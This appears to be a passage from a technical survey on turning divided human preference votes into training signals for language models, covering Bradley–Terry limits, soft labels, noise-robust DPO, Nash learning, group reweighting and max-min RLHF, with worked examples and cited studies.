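One might hope to learn the strength of people's preferences from their inconsistency. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model individually, someone with a weak preference will sometimes vote the other way, while someone with a strong one rarely will. Shirali and colleagues prove that pooled votes still don't reveal the average. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by two points and 30% prefer B to A by six. On average, B is better by 0.4 points. The votes for A come to

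$$0.7 \times \sigma(2) + 0.3 \times \sigma(-6) = 62\%$$

and a reward model fitted to them puts A 0.48 points ahead. A population in which everyone preferred A by 0.48 points would produce the same votes. The logistic function flattens out for large gaps, so the minority's six-point preference has hardly more influence on the vote than a three-point one would.

Knowing which votes came from the same person helps distinguish a divided population from one where everyone has the same mild preference. If asked twice, 54% of people in the divided population would choose A both times, compared with 38% if everyone had the same mild preference. Shirali and colleagues use this information to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and correct the DPO loss accordingly. The developer only needs to know which pairs of votes came from the same rater, not who the raters are.

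With more information, a loss function can find the policy with the greatest average benefit exactly. Suppose a population has *n* equally common types of people, and one person of each type votes on every pair. If the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone chooses A rather than everyone choosing B are $e^{n\bar{d}}$, where $\bar{d}$ is the average preference for A in points, so the average can be calculated from the unanimous votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds this optimum has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree. To use the other votes too, a developer can train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, though this takes more resources.

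One test of the unanimous-vote method used Llama-3-8B and simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. The resulting reward model agreed with the true average preference on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on one random rater's vote per pair. For policies trained without a reward model, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation repeatedly drew votes from the three types of rater until they agreed, which would require many more votes from real people.

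All these methods infer how strongly a rater prefers an output from how consistently the rater chooses it. A careful rater who always gives the same answer will seem to have a lot to gain, and a hurried rater who has more to gain will seem nearly indifferent. The estimates are therefore averages of benefit only if all raters make mistakes equally often for a given difference in benefit, which amounts to assuming that people's benefits are comparable.

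### How much benefit a voting rule can lose

Votes can't identify the best output with certainty, so researchers measure how bad a rule's choice could be by its distortion. Distortion is the highest average benefit any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit of the chosen policy, in the worst case consistent with the votes. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 5 means another policy might have given people five times the average benefit.

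Suppose benefits range from 0 to 1 and a rater prefers A to B with probability σ(10*d*), where *d* is A's benefit to that rater minus B's. Output A gives 69% of people a benefit of 0.1 and the other 31% nothing. Output B gives the 31% a benefit of 1 and the 69% nothing. A receives 50.4% of the votes because the 69% choose it 73% of the time, even though they gain little from it. But A's average benefit is 0.069 and B's is 0.31, so a developer who follows the majority rejects an output with 4.5 times the benefit.

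Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large such losses can be, and Halpern and colleagues summarise their results. The bounds depend on η, which multiplies the difference in benefit and was 10 in the example. When each rater makes one comparison, every rule has a distortion of at least about η/2 for large η. A Bradley–Terry model that always leads to the output with the highest Borda count has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and at most a constant times η². The usual method can therefore lose at least twice as much as the best possible method.

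These guarantees cover the worst case, so they don't predict how much is lost on a typical prompt. They also assume that everyone's benefits can be compared on a single scale from 0 to 1.

### Reward models that keep track of disagreement

A reward model can at least record that its training data conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each output a distribution of scores instead of a single number. They tested these models on Anthropic's data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the comparisons by the opposite criterion, so that a model couldn't infer the criterion from the prompt.

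They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A standard reward model trained only on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. A model that predicts a distribution of scores did so 32.1% of the time when they ranked answers by the distribution's average, and 13.4% when they ranked them by its first percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model trained on both.

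The improvement came from using the distribution cautiously, by ranking answers on a low percentile of their scores. Each answer is then in effect ranked by the criterion on which it does worst, which suits requests for dangerous help. On the necklace question, this method would penalise both the short and the long answer because some raters dislike each one, and favour an answer that nobody strongly dislikes.

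### How the policy amplifies a small gap

The policy can turn a narrow lead into near certainty. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy's odds between two outputs are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

If 60% of raters prefer A to B, a Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.405 points higher. Dividing by a penalty β of 0.1 gives 4.05, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^4.05, or about 58. If A and B were the only possible outputs and equally likely before training, the trained policy produces A 98% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other votes and penalties.

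| Vote for A | Score gap | A's frequency, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | Over 99.99% |

In effect, the policy raises the odds of the vote to the power 1/β. The reward model in this example is perfectly accurate and correctly predicts that 40% of people prefer B. The minority's preference disappears because of the penalty setting, so collecting more votes or training a better reward model won't restore it. DPO has the same optimal policy, so it amplifies the gap just as much if training reaches the optimum. Stopping early leaves the policy closer to its starting point.

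The starting model matters more when the penalty is strong. If it produced A 10% of the time and B 90%, the optimal policy would produce A 87% of the time with β at 0.1, but only 14% with β at 1. A strong penalty therefore makes the policy represent the text that the starting model learned from rather than the raters.

Amplification also makes aggregation errors more serious. In the five-rater example, red leads blue by only 0.31 points. If the three colours are equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, the policy answers red 95% of the time and blue 5%, although three of the five raters prefer blue.

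### Should outputs match the votes?

When outputs that a minority prefers nearly disappear, researchers call it preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues argue that if 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, a fairer policy would produce them 60% and 40% of the time, which they call preference matching. When a single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the votes, each answer's matching frequency is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its score.

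If the starting model produces two outputs equally often, setting β to 1 makes the trained policy's output frequencies match the split in the raters' votes. A developer could get this match from any starting model by replacing the KL penalty with a reward for the entropy of the policy's outputs, a measure of their variety. With a weight of 1 on the entropy, the optimal frequencies are proportional to $e^r$ regardless of the starting model.

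This would be dangerous if applied to all possible text, because bad answers vastly outnumber good ones. A garbled string that scores ten points below a good answer would appear only 0.005% as often, but a million such strings would together appear 45 times as often as the good answer. The developer would first have to limit the policy to sensible outputs, which is one function of the KL penalty.

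Matching the votes also satisfies fewer people. If a user prefers the short necklace answer with probability 60% and the policy gives it 60% of the time, the user gets the preferred length with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A policy that always gives the short answer satisfies 60% of users. Matching gives both groups some answers of the wrong length, which may be worth the eight-point drop if the same people would otherwise always get the length they don't want. But the system could satisfy everyone by asking which length they want.

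For a question of fact, matching the raters' split is a mistake. If 60% of raters choose the right algorithm for finding a generator and 40% choose the sieve of Eratosthenes, users shouldn't get the sieve 40% of the time. The policy should concentrate on one answer when there is good evidence that the answer is correct. It also shouldn't give dangerous instructions some of the time just because a minority of raters liked them.

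### Training on preferences without scores

A reward model can't represent a cycle because it gives each output a single score. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses a preference model, which takes two outputs and predicts what share of people prefer the first. This model can represent a cycle. Training becomes a game between two policies. Each produces an output, and its payoff is the share of people who prefer its output to the other's. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat on average. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself.

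Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that without a penalty this approach leads to a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that assigns probabilities to the options instead of choosing one. For each pair, let $M(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z* minus the share who prefer *z* to *y*. A lottery *p* is maximal if, for every option *z*,

$$\sum_y p(y)\, M(y,z) \geq 0$$

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery chooses it every time. In the five-rater example, it always chooses blue, whether or not green is an option. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it gives each colour a probability of one third.

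The probabilities don't generally match people's first choices. Suppose 30 people have Ana's ranking, 30 have Bob's and 30 have Carla's. The lottery again gives each colour one third. Then ten more people join and rank green first, blue second and red third. Red now beats blue 60–40, blue beats green 60–40, and green beats red 70–30. The maximal lottery gives blue 50%, and red and green 25% each.

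Adding people who put green first has lowered green's probability. These newcomers also prefer blue to red, which weakens red, the only colour that beats blue, and blue beats green. The lottery meets its definition exactly, because its wins and losses against any single colour cancel out. But a developer who wanted the mixture to show how opinion divides would be misled.

Nash learning also does not help a minority when there is a Condorcet winner. If two outputs split the vote 51–49, it gives the first a probability of 100%, whereas a policy trained on a Bradley–Terry reward model with β at 0.1 gives it 60%. Adding a KL penalty to the game makes the result less extreme, as it does in ordinary RLHF. The method therefore addresses cycles and majority favourites that lose on Borda count, but it can make preference collapse worse.

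Nash learning's strongest advantage concerns average benefit. Halpern and colleagues report that it reaches the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee, about η/2. As a weakness, they find that near-copies of an answer can affect a maximal lottery, however close they are, although exact copies don't. A language model that produces many slight variations of one answer can therefore influence the result.

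Xiao and colleagues propose a different target for cases where no single set of scores can fit a population's votes. They divide people into groups whose votes a Bradley–Terry model can fit, match the preferences within each group, and average the results in proportion to group size. They suggest approximating this average by the share of people who rank each output first. The table compares the methods on the five raters, with equal starting probabilities for the three colours.

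| Method | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores, β = 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Bradley–Terry scores, β = 0.1 | 95% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Share of first choices | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Matching first choices keeps both sides' favourites and drops the colour that was nobody's first choice. It also ignores that blue's supporters would all accept red as their second choice. This method requires each rater's favourite among all the outputs, which is easy to collect for three colours. But each rater sees only a few of a chatbot's possible answers, and the favourite among those depends on what the language model happened to produce.

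## Choosing the training label for a contested pair

Reward models and policies learn from the label on each pair, and the developer decides what that label records. Suppose five raters vote 3–2 for the short necklace answer. The table shows seven ways to use that vote. In the table, *d* is the short answer's score minus the long answer's, and the third column gives the value of *d* that minimises the loss when the model trains on this pair alone.

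The last column covers a large set of similar pairs, assuming that 60% of people prefer the short answer, five random raters vote on each pair, and the model gives every pair the same gap. The developer declares a tie or removes the pair only when the vote is 3–2 in either direction.

| Label | Loss for the 3–2 pair | Gap for this pair alone | Gap across many similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | No limit | 0.77 |
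| Five separate votes | $-3\log\sigma(d) - 2\log\sigma(-d)$ | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Soft label | $-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)$ | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Required margin of 0.2 | $-\log\sigma(d - 0.2)$ | No limit | 1.00 |
| Reduced weight of 0.51 | $-0.51\log\sigma(d)$ | No limit | 0.85 |
| Tie | $-0.5\log\sigma(d) - 0.5\log\sigma(-d)$ | 0 | 0.51 |
| Removal | None | Depends on other pairs | 1.35 |

A gap of 0.41 predicts the true 60% share. Training on majority labels across many pairs widens the gap to 0.77, because the short answer wins 68% of the panels. The gap stops growing there because some panels have a majority for the long answer.

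Removing pairs with close votes produces the widest gap. It discards 58% of the pairs, and the short answer wins 79% of the rest, because lopsided votes usually favour the more popular answer. A developer who removes close votes to avoid taking sides therefore ends up with a model that favours short answers more than one trained on majority labels would.

### Separate votes and soft labels

Five separate votes have exactly five times the loss of one soft label:

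$$-3\log\sigma(d) - 2\log\sigma(-d) = 5\,\big[-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

Both losses are smallest when σ(*d*) is 0.6. The factor of five matters only when the number of votes varies between pairs, as in HelpSteer2, where each pair has three to five.

Suppose a second, very similar pair has a single vote, for the long answer, and the model has to give both pairs the same score gap. If each vote counts separately, the total is 3–3 and the gap is zero. If each pair gets one soft label instead, the labels are 60% and 0% for the short answer. They average 30%, so the model puts the long answer 0.85 points ahead. If the six raters are a random sample of one population, 3–3 is the better summary. But if the developer asks for extra votes whenever the first raters disagree, counting votes separately gives prompts more influence just because raters disagreed about them.

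A developer can also use every vote without giving any pair extra weight. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained a model on one vote per item in each pass through the data, either drawing the vote at random or cycling through the recorded votes. They prove that random draws give the same expected loss as a soft label. Individual updates are noisier, most of all on items where raters disagree.

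They tested this on 10,000 small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories, and measured how improbable the full set of human labels was under each model's predictions (lower is better). Models trained on majority labels scored 0.728, those trained on soft labels 0.510, and those trained on random draws 0.505. With only five votes per image, soft labels scored 0.586 and random draws 0.560, though this comparison used just five training runs. When the model was trained on the same randomly drawn vote for 50 passes before the next draw, the score worsened to 0.669.

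Those models were trained for 200 passes through the data. Reward models are often trained for only one or two. With so few passes, using one vote per pass would leave most of the votes unused, so a soft label or separate votes would be safer.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the general case for soft labels, because when raters disagree systematically, the share of votes is a far better estimate of how people judge an item than any one vote. But the gains can be small. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared training methods for detecting sexism in Arabic comments. With soft labels or models of individual raters, the predictions agreed with people on different comments than with majority labels, but none of 16 comparisons with majority labels showed a clear difference in overall accuracy. The soft-label models were also only slightly better than a simple word-count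 method at ranking disputed comments above undisputed ones.

### Soft labels from small panels

Even soft labels have no finite gap when the vote is unanimous, because a 5–0 vote sets the target at 100%. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, avoid this by adding *c* imaginary votes to each side:

$$\text{target for A} = \frac{v_A + c}{v_A + v_B + 2c}$$

With *c* = 1, a 3–2 vote gives a target of 57% and a gap of 0.29, while a 5–0 vote gives 86% and a gap of 1.79. The imaginary votes affect the target less as real votes accumulate. When *c* = 1, the target is the expected population share given the votes, assuming every share was equally likely beforehand.

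Cho and colleagues tested the method on Reddit comments. In one post, a user asks whether other people also cut the sugar in recipes, and four replies have 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. With a majority label, 15 against 14 counts as just as clear a win as 101 against 9. However, people voted on each comment separately rather than choosing between the two in a pair, and a comment can collect more votes because it appeared earlier.

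For LLaMA 7B, a small language model, the method raised DPO's win rate against the model's starting point from 32.7% to 55.4% on one benchmark. Setting the target at 70% for every recorded winner, whatever the vote, raised it to 52.1%. Most of the gain didn't depend on the vote counts, and may have come from setting a finite gap between the two responses in each pair. For Pythia 2.8B, another small model, using the vote counts raised the win rate from 55.9% to 57.1%, which is within the margin of error. The fixed target lowered it from 55.9% to 49.6%.

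The label should also count raters who call the two answers equal. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each answer. If two raters in MultiPref prefer A, one prefers B and one calls it a tie, the soft label is 62.5% for A.

### Required margins and reduced weights

Other methods keep the majority label but make it count for less when the vote is close. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, made an early attempt with a required margin. If *k* of *n* votes favour one answer, the margin and the loss are

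$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}, \qquad L = -\log\sigma(d - m)$$

The margin is 0.2 for a 3–2 vote and 1 for a 5–0 vote, so the unanimous pair needs a gap 0.8 points wider to reach the same loss. No gap is wide enough to stop training on either pair. A tied vote has a margin of zero, but it still has the same loss as an ordinary win for whichever answer the dataset records as the winner.

Padmakumar and colleagues had only one human choice per pair, so they asked a language model, Llama-3 70B, for ten judgements on each and calculated the margin from those. The human choice still decided the winner. This can backfire because the formula doesn't account for which answer the ten judgements favour. If the human chose A and nine of the ten judgements favour B, the margin is 0.8 and training requires an especially wide gap in favour of A.

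In a test of the method, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs where more than one answer could be correct, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the other 44, it barely changed. The largest gain, from 0.472 to 0.658, was on the 25 pairs from PRISM, but with that few pairs, a correlation of 0.472 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.73. The experiment also measured agreement with three people's guesses about public opinion, which may differ from actual public opinion.

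Reducing a pair's weight, as Huang and colleagues did in their reliability-weighted training, slows the growth of the gap without limiting it. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) builds the reduction into the logistic function. If a share *q* of raters prefers the winner, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big((2q-1)\,d\big)$$

A 3–2 vote multiplies the gap by 0.2, so at the start of training it pushes the scores apart only a fifth as hard as a unanimous vote. The paper calls this implicit filtering. The filtering weakens as the gaps grow, because the push from a unanimous pair fades faster than the push from a 3–2 pair. Once both gaps exceed about 2.5 points, the 3–2 pair pushes harder.

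The same paper criticises soft labels for fitting the votes too closely. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the policy trained on soft labels was most likely to choose an action that was common in the data but had a low reward. The geometric method favoured actions with high rewards. This is a good objection if the developer regards votes as imperfect signs of which output is best, but a developer who wants the reward model to predict how people divide needs it to fit the votes. The paper also reports better results on language tasks, but a language model supplied the soft labels, so these results don't show how the method handles disagreement between people.

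A developer who wants a finite gap without a soft label's logistic loss can use IPO, which sets the same target gap for every pair. The version for split votes multiplies that target by 2*q* − 1, so the target gap for a 3–2 vote is one fifth of the gap for a unanimous vote.

### Corrections for random mistakes

Label smoothing and noise-robust DPO both assume that some recorded winners are mistakes, but they change a split vote in opposite directions. Let ε be the assumed chance that a label is the wrong way round, $L_w$ the usual loss for the recorded winner, and $L_l$ the loss if the two answers swapped places. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare

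$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)L_w + \varepsilon L_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L_w - \varepsilon L_l}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Smoothing keeps the model from becoming too certain. With ε at 10%, a recorded win has a target of 90% and a gap of 2.20. The robust loss is meant to recover the labels that raters would have given without mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that on average it equals the ordinary loss on those labels. If the developer applies each loss to all the votes and 60% of them favour A, the targets for A are as follows.

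| Assumed rate of mistakes | Target with smoothing | Target with robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 56% | 67% |
| 30% | 54% | 75% |
| 40% | 52% | 100% |

The robust target is (0.6 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If two thirds of people really prefer A and everyone records the wrong answer 20% of the time, 60% of the votes will favour A, and the robust loss with ε = 0.2 recovers the true two-thirds share.

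Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, and 40% of people consistently prefer B. The votes are the same, but the correct target is 60%. A developer who assumes that 20% of votes are mistakes would dismiss some of the real dissent as error and raise the target to 67%. Assuming 40% would turn a 3–2 split into a target of 100%, training the model as if everyone preferred A. *ROPO* (2024), another noise-robust method, cites estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noise, and its examples of noise include ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones.

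The share of votes on one pair can't show which row of the table is right, but repeated judgements can help. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each choice had two possible outcomes and mistakes were independent, a mistake rate of 20% would produce that figure. When people had first called an answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), which corresponds to a mistake rate of 29% under the same assumptions.

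These rates are rough because they come from ten people, and they may include real changes of mind. They also show that a single mistake rate for a whole dataset is unrealistic, since raters are less consistent on close pairs and a rate that suits those pairs is too high for obvious ones. A developer can check the assumption of a constant rate against pairs where one answer is plainly better. If 97% of raters choose the better answer, a constant mistake rate can't be more than 3%, and a 40% minority on another pair must have another explanation.

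The robust loss also works poorly on a single label. With ε at 10%, the target probability for a recorded win is 112.5%. No model can reach that, so the push toward it never falls below a fifth of its initial strength. The correction works only when opposing labels on similar pairs balance it. Mistaken labels also increase uncertainty. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the estimation error is 2.5 times as large when 30% of labels are wrong as when none are.

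In their experiments, which added random reversals to the labels, robust DPO withstood the noise better than ordinary DPO or smoothing. Cho and colleagues then tested it on the Reddit votes without adding reversals, and it did worse than ordinary DPO for both language models and both mistake rates they tried (10% and 30%). Differences of opinion among readers could explain this, but so could a poor choice of mistake rate.

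### A range of scores for each answer

A different label isn't the only way to represent disagreement. The ordinal probabilistic reward model, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces, gives each answer a probability for every rating on a scale. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s} p_A(s) \sum_{t < s} p_B(t)$$

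The paper argues that such a model can represent disagreement with a distribution that has more than one peak. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 9, answer A gets a 9 with probability 60% and a 1 with probability 40%, while answer B always gets a 5. A then beats B 60% of the time, as in a 3–2 vote.

The labels affect whether the model learns such a distribution. Training minimises −log *P*(*A* ≻ *B*) when A is the recorded winner, so a majority label for A pushes A's ratings towards the top of the scale and B's towards the bottom. Recording each vote separately would preserve the 60% share, but it wouldn't show which answer divides people. The votes would be split the same way if A always got a 5 and B got a 9 with probability 40% and a 1 with probability 60%. Comparisons with other answers, or direct ratings of each one, could help identify the divisive answer.

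The method did well on four benchmarks, using language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. These benchmarks measure how often a model picks the recorded winner, so a high score doesn't show that the spread of ratings matches the spread of opinion.

### Five ways of handling disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these choices using one set of human ratings. Each of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated five responses to prompts about gender, scoring them from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 responses had an average of 3.1 raters each, and raters gave different scores in 85.3% of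 cases.

The researchers used the toxicity ratings to build five training sets and trained seven language models on each with DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from the untrained models. The label counts follow from the design, except the last, which is an estimate based on the rate of disagreement.

| Training labels | Number of labels | Change in toxicity |
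|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote, which they define as the most common rating. They conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information about safety.

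Keeping every rating provided three times as many labels as majority voting and about 20 times as many as requiring unanimity. The researchers gave each demographic group the same number of ratings when comparing groups, but they report no such adjustment when comparing these methods. Differences in the amount of data could therefore explain much of the advantage of keeping every rating and much of the poor result for unanimous responses.

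Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both keep one label per response. It reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting did and performed about as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. But the result weakens the case for preserving disagreement, because averaging also turns disagreement into a single label.

The majority condition also included labels that no majority had chosen. When two raters disagreed, or three gave three different scores, the researchers broke the tie at random. The "majority" label was then one rater's score, which may be why majority voting did little better than choosing one rater. This problem can't arise when five people choose between two answers. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, a 3–2 vote for A averages 0.6, which rounds to 1, so averaging and majority voting give the same label. Ali and colleagues'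 results are therefore of little use in deciding how to label a 3–2 vote.

A similar pattern appeared with simpler rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. But the two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

A toxicity score also cannot show whether a model represents minority views. A model that refused every request would score close to zero without representing anyone's views. Men in the study tended to rate responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. If the minority thinks a response is harmless, representing its view faithfully could make the toxicity score worse. To measure how faithfully a model represents each group, researchers would have to compare the model's predictions with the ratings that group gives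 to new responses. GPT-4o-mini's scores also reflect one definition of toxicity, which the researchers checked against two experts on 50 responses.

### Evidence on removing contested pairs

Many projects remove samples that raters disagree on as quality control. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers text, images and other media, dropped 15% of its samples because raters could not reach a consensus. The raters were a small group of doctoral students working from explicit written criteria. On such a task, a lasting split suggests that the criterion or the sample is unclear, which is a fair reason to leave the sample out of a benchmark.

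*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only pairs with a "much better" rating to test its models, because people's slight preferences were so inconsistent. This makes the test more reliable, but a good score doesn't show how the models handle close pairs.

Some results favour filtering in training as well. Huang and colleagues improved a model's win rate by removing the pairs on which raters were least confident. Liu and colleagues checked existing labels with two reward models, keeping a label when both agreed with it and reversing it when they disagreed. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its reversals. With an older reward model, those figures were 69% and 57%. A good filter can evidently find many labels that most people would call wrong.

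Yet a label isn't necessarily a mistake just because most people disagree with it. Suppose 70% of people prefer short answers, and a filter reverses every label in which a long answer won. People would agree with 70% of the reversals, even though every original label was someone's honest choice. Liu and colleagues' 92% suggests that most of their reversals involved clearer cases. They measured the quality of labels in a large dataset but did not test the effect of removing pairs on which several raters disagreed.

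### Matching the label to the question

The same vote can justify different soft labels, depending on what the developer wants to know. For a question about public preference, the target is the share of people who prefer A, which Cho and colleagues' formula estimates. For a checkable fact, the target is the probability that A is correct. The table compares the two, adding one imaginary vote to each side to estimate preference and assuming independent raters who are right 70% of the time to estimate correctness.

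| Vote for A | Estimated share who prefer A | Probability that A is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 57% | 70% |
| 4–1 | 71% | 93% |
| 5–0 | 86% | 99% |
| 51–50 | 50% | 70% |

A majority label is a reasonable shortcut for the factual question when the probability is high, and noise-robust training also suits that question, if mistakes are random. Correlated errors would lower the figures in the last column. If an expert has checked the answer, the label should record the expert's finding.

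Separate votes or soft labels best suit public preference. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) also recommends soft labels where preferences are subjective and disagreement is legitimate. Separate votes are simpler when every pair has the same number of raters, and soft labels are better when the number varies for reasons unrelated to the question. Both preserve only the share of raters who preferred each output, so the policy can still favor the majority's choice almost every time after a 60–40 split.

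A tie label suits two answers that raters like equally. It misrepresents a pair on which raters have strong and opposite preferences, as they may for the two answers about disciplining a pet. Equal scores would train the policy to treat those answers as equally good. Reduced weight and required margins are useful when a close vote probably means that raters found the pair hard to judge, but they still teach the model to prefer the majority's choice.

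Removal works best for broken samples, such as a garbled answer or an unclear instruction that the developer can't repair. It is risky for disputes about safety or refusals, because users will ask those questions whether or not the training data include them. The reward model then extrapolates from other pairs, and nobody has decided what the system should do. Removing every contested pair would also discard more than a third of a dataset like MultiPref. Keeping the removed pairs in a separate file lets the developer send factual disputes to an expert, collect more votes on matters of taste, and make an explicit decision about the rest.

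## Weighting groups and training for more than one view

A soft label records how raters divided on a pair, but the raters may not resemble the people who will use the system. Suppose half of a system's users are over 40, while only 10 of its 100 raters are. An informal answer wins the votes of 54 of the 90 younger raters (60%) and 2 of the 10 older ones (20%), which gives it 56% of all votes. Population reweighting gives each group its share of the users instead of its share of the raters:

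$$p = \sum_g s_g\, p_g = 0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 40\%$$

Here $s_g$ is the influence of group *g* and $p_g$ is the share of its raters who prefer the informal answer, which now loses. But each older rater counts nine times as much as a younger one, and ten people are a small sample of half the users. The standard error rises from 5.0 to 6.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 53%, so the informal answer may still be the more popular one. If rater *i* has weight $w_i$, the number of equally weighted raters who would give about the same precision is

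$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which comes to 36 here. Recruiting 50 people from each group would have reduced the standard error to 4.5 points. Reweighting also assumes that the ten older raters resemble older users in general. If all ten came from an online work platform, they may be unusually used to informal writing, and a larger weight only gives that bias more influence.

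A developer can use the same formula to give a minority more influence than its share of users. Suppose a remark targets a group that makes up 5% of users, and 80% of that group call it harmful, compared with 30% of everyone else. Weighted by population, 32.5% call it harmful. If the developer gives the targeted group half the total weight, ten times its share, the figure rises to 55%. The people affected may know more or have more to lose, which can justify the extra weight, but the developer shouldn't present the 55% as an estimate of what users think.

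Weighting groups by their share of the population doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, had language models generate several perspectives for each demographic group and combined them to predict how a population would answer survey questions. Weighting all groups equally gave better predictions overall than weighting them by size, partly because the errors were larger for the groups with larger weights. These opinions were simulated, but weighting human ratings by group size can also make an estimate worse if the largest group's ratings are the least reliable.

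### Training for the worst-off group

A single reward model can predict a small group's choices worse than chance. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a shared reward model predicted the first group's choices 66.8% of the time and the second group's 70.4% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, the model's accuracy was 71.6% for the first group and 42.0% for the second. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes such failures to the training objective itself and recommends preserving differences between groups when training reward models, though it also relies on controlled data and fixed groups.

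Max-min training replaces the average with the score of the worst-off group. Chakraborty and colleagues' method has three steps.

1. Find the groups. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable. It then retrains each model on its assigned raters and repeats both operations until the assignments settle.
2. Keep one reward model for each group.
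3. Train the policy in rounds. In each round, the algorithm calculates the policy's average score under every reward model, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to raise that group's score.

With the usual KL penalty, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Suppose 80% of people belong to a group that scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 0, and the other 20% score A at 0 and B at 2. If we ignore the penalty, a policy that maximises the average score always gives A, and the minority's score is 0. If the policy gives A with probability *q*, the groups' average scores are 3*q* and 2(1 − *q*). The lower score is highest when the two are equal, at *q* = 0.4, where both are 1.2.

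*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves a simple version of this contrast. If a change in the policy benefits a majority by some amount and harms the already worst-off minority by the same amount, it raises the average but lowers the max-min objective.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-2 generated film reviews for a majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. The minority made up 20% of the data. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the experiment didn't require either group to give anything up.

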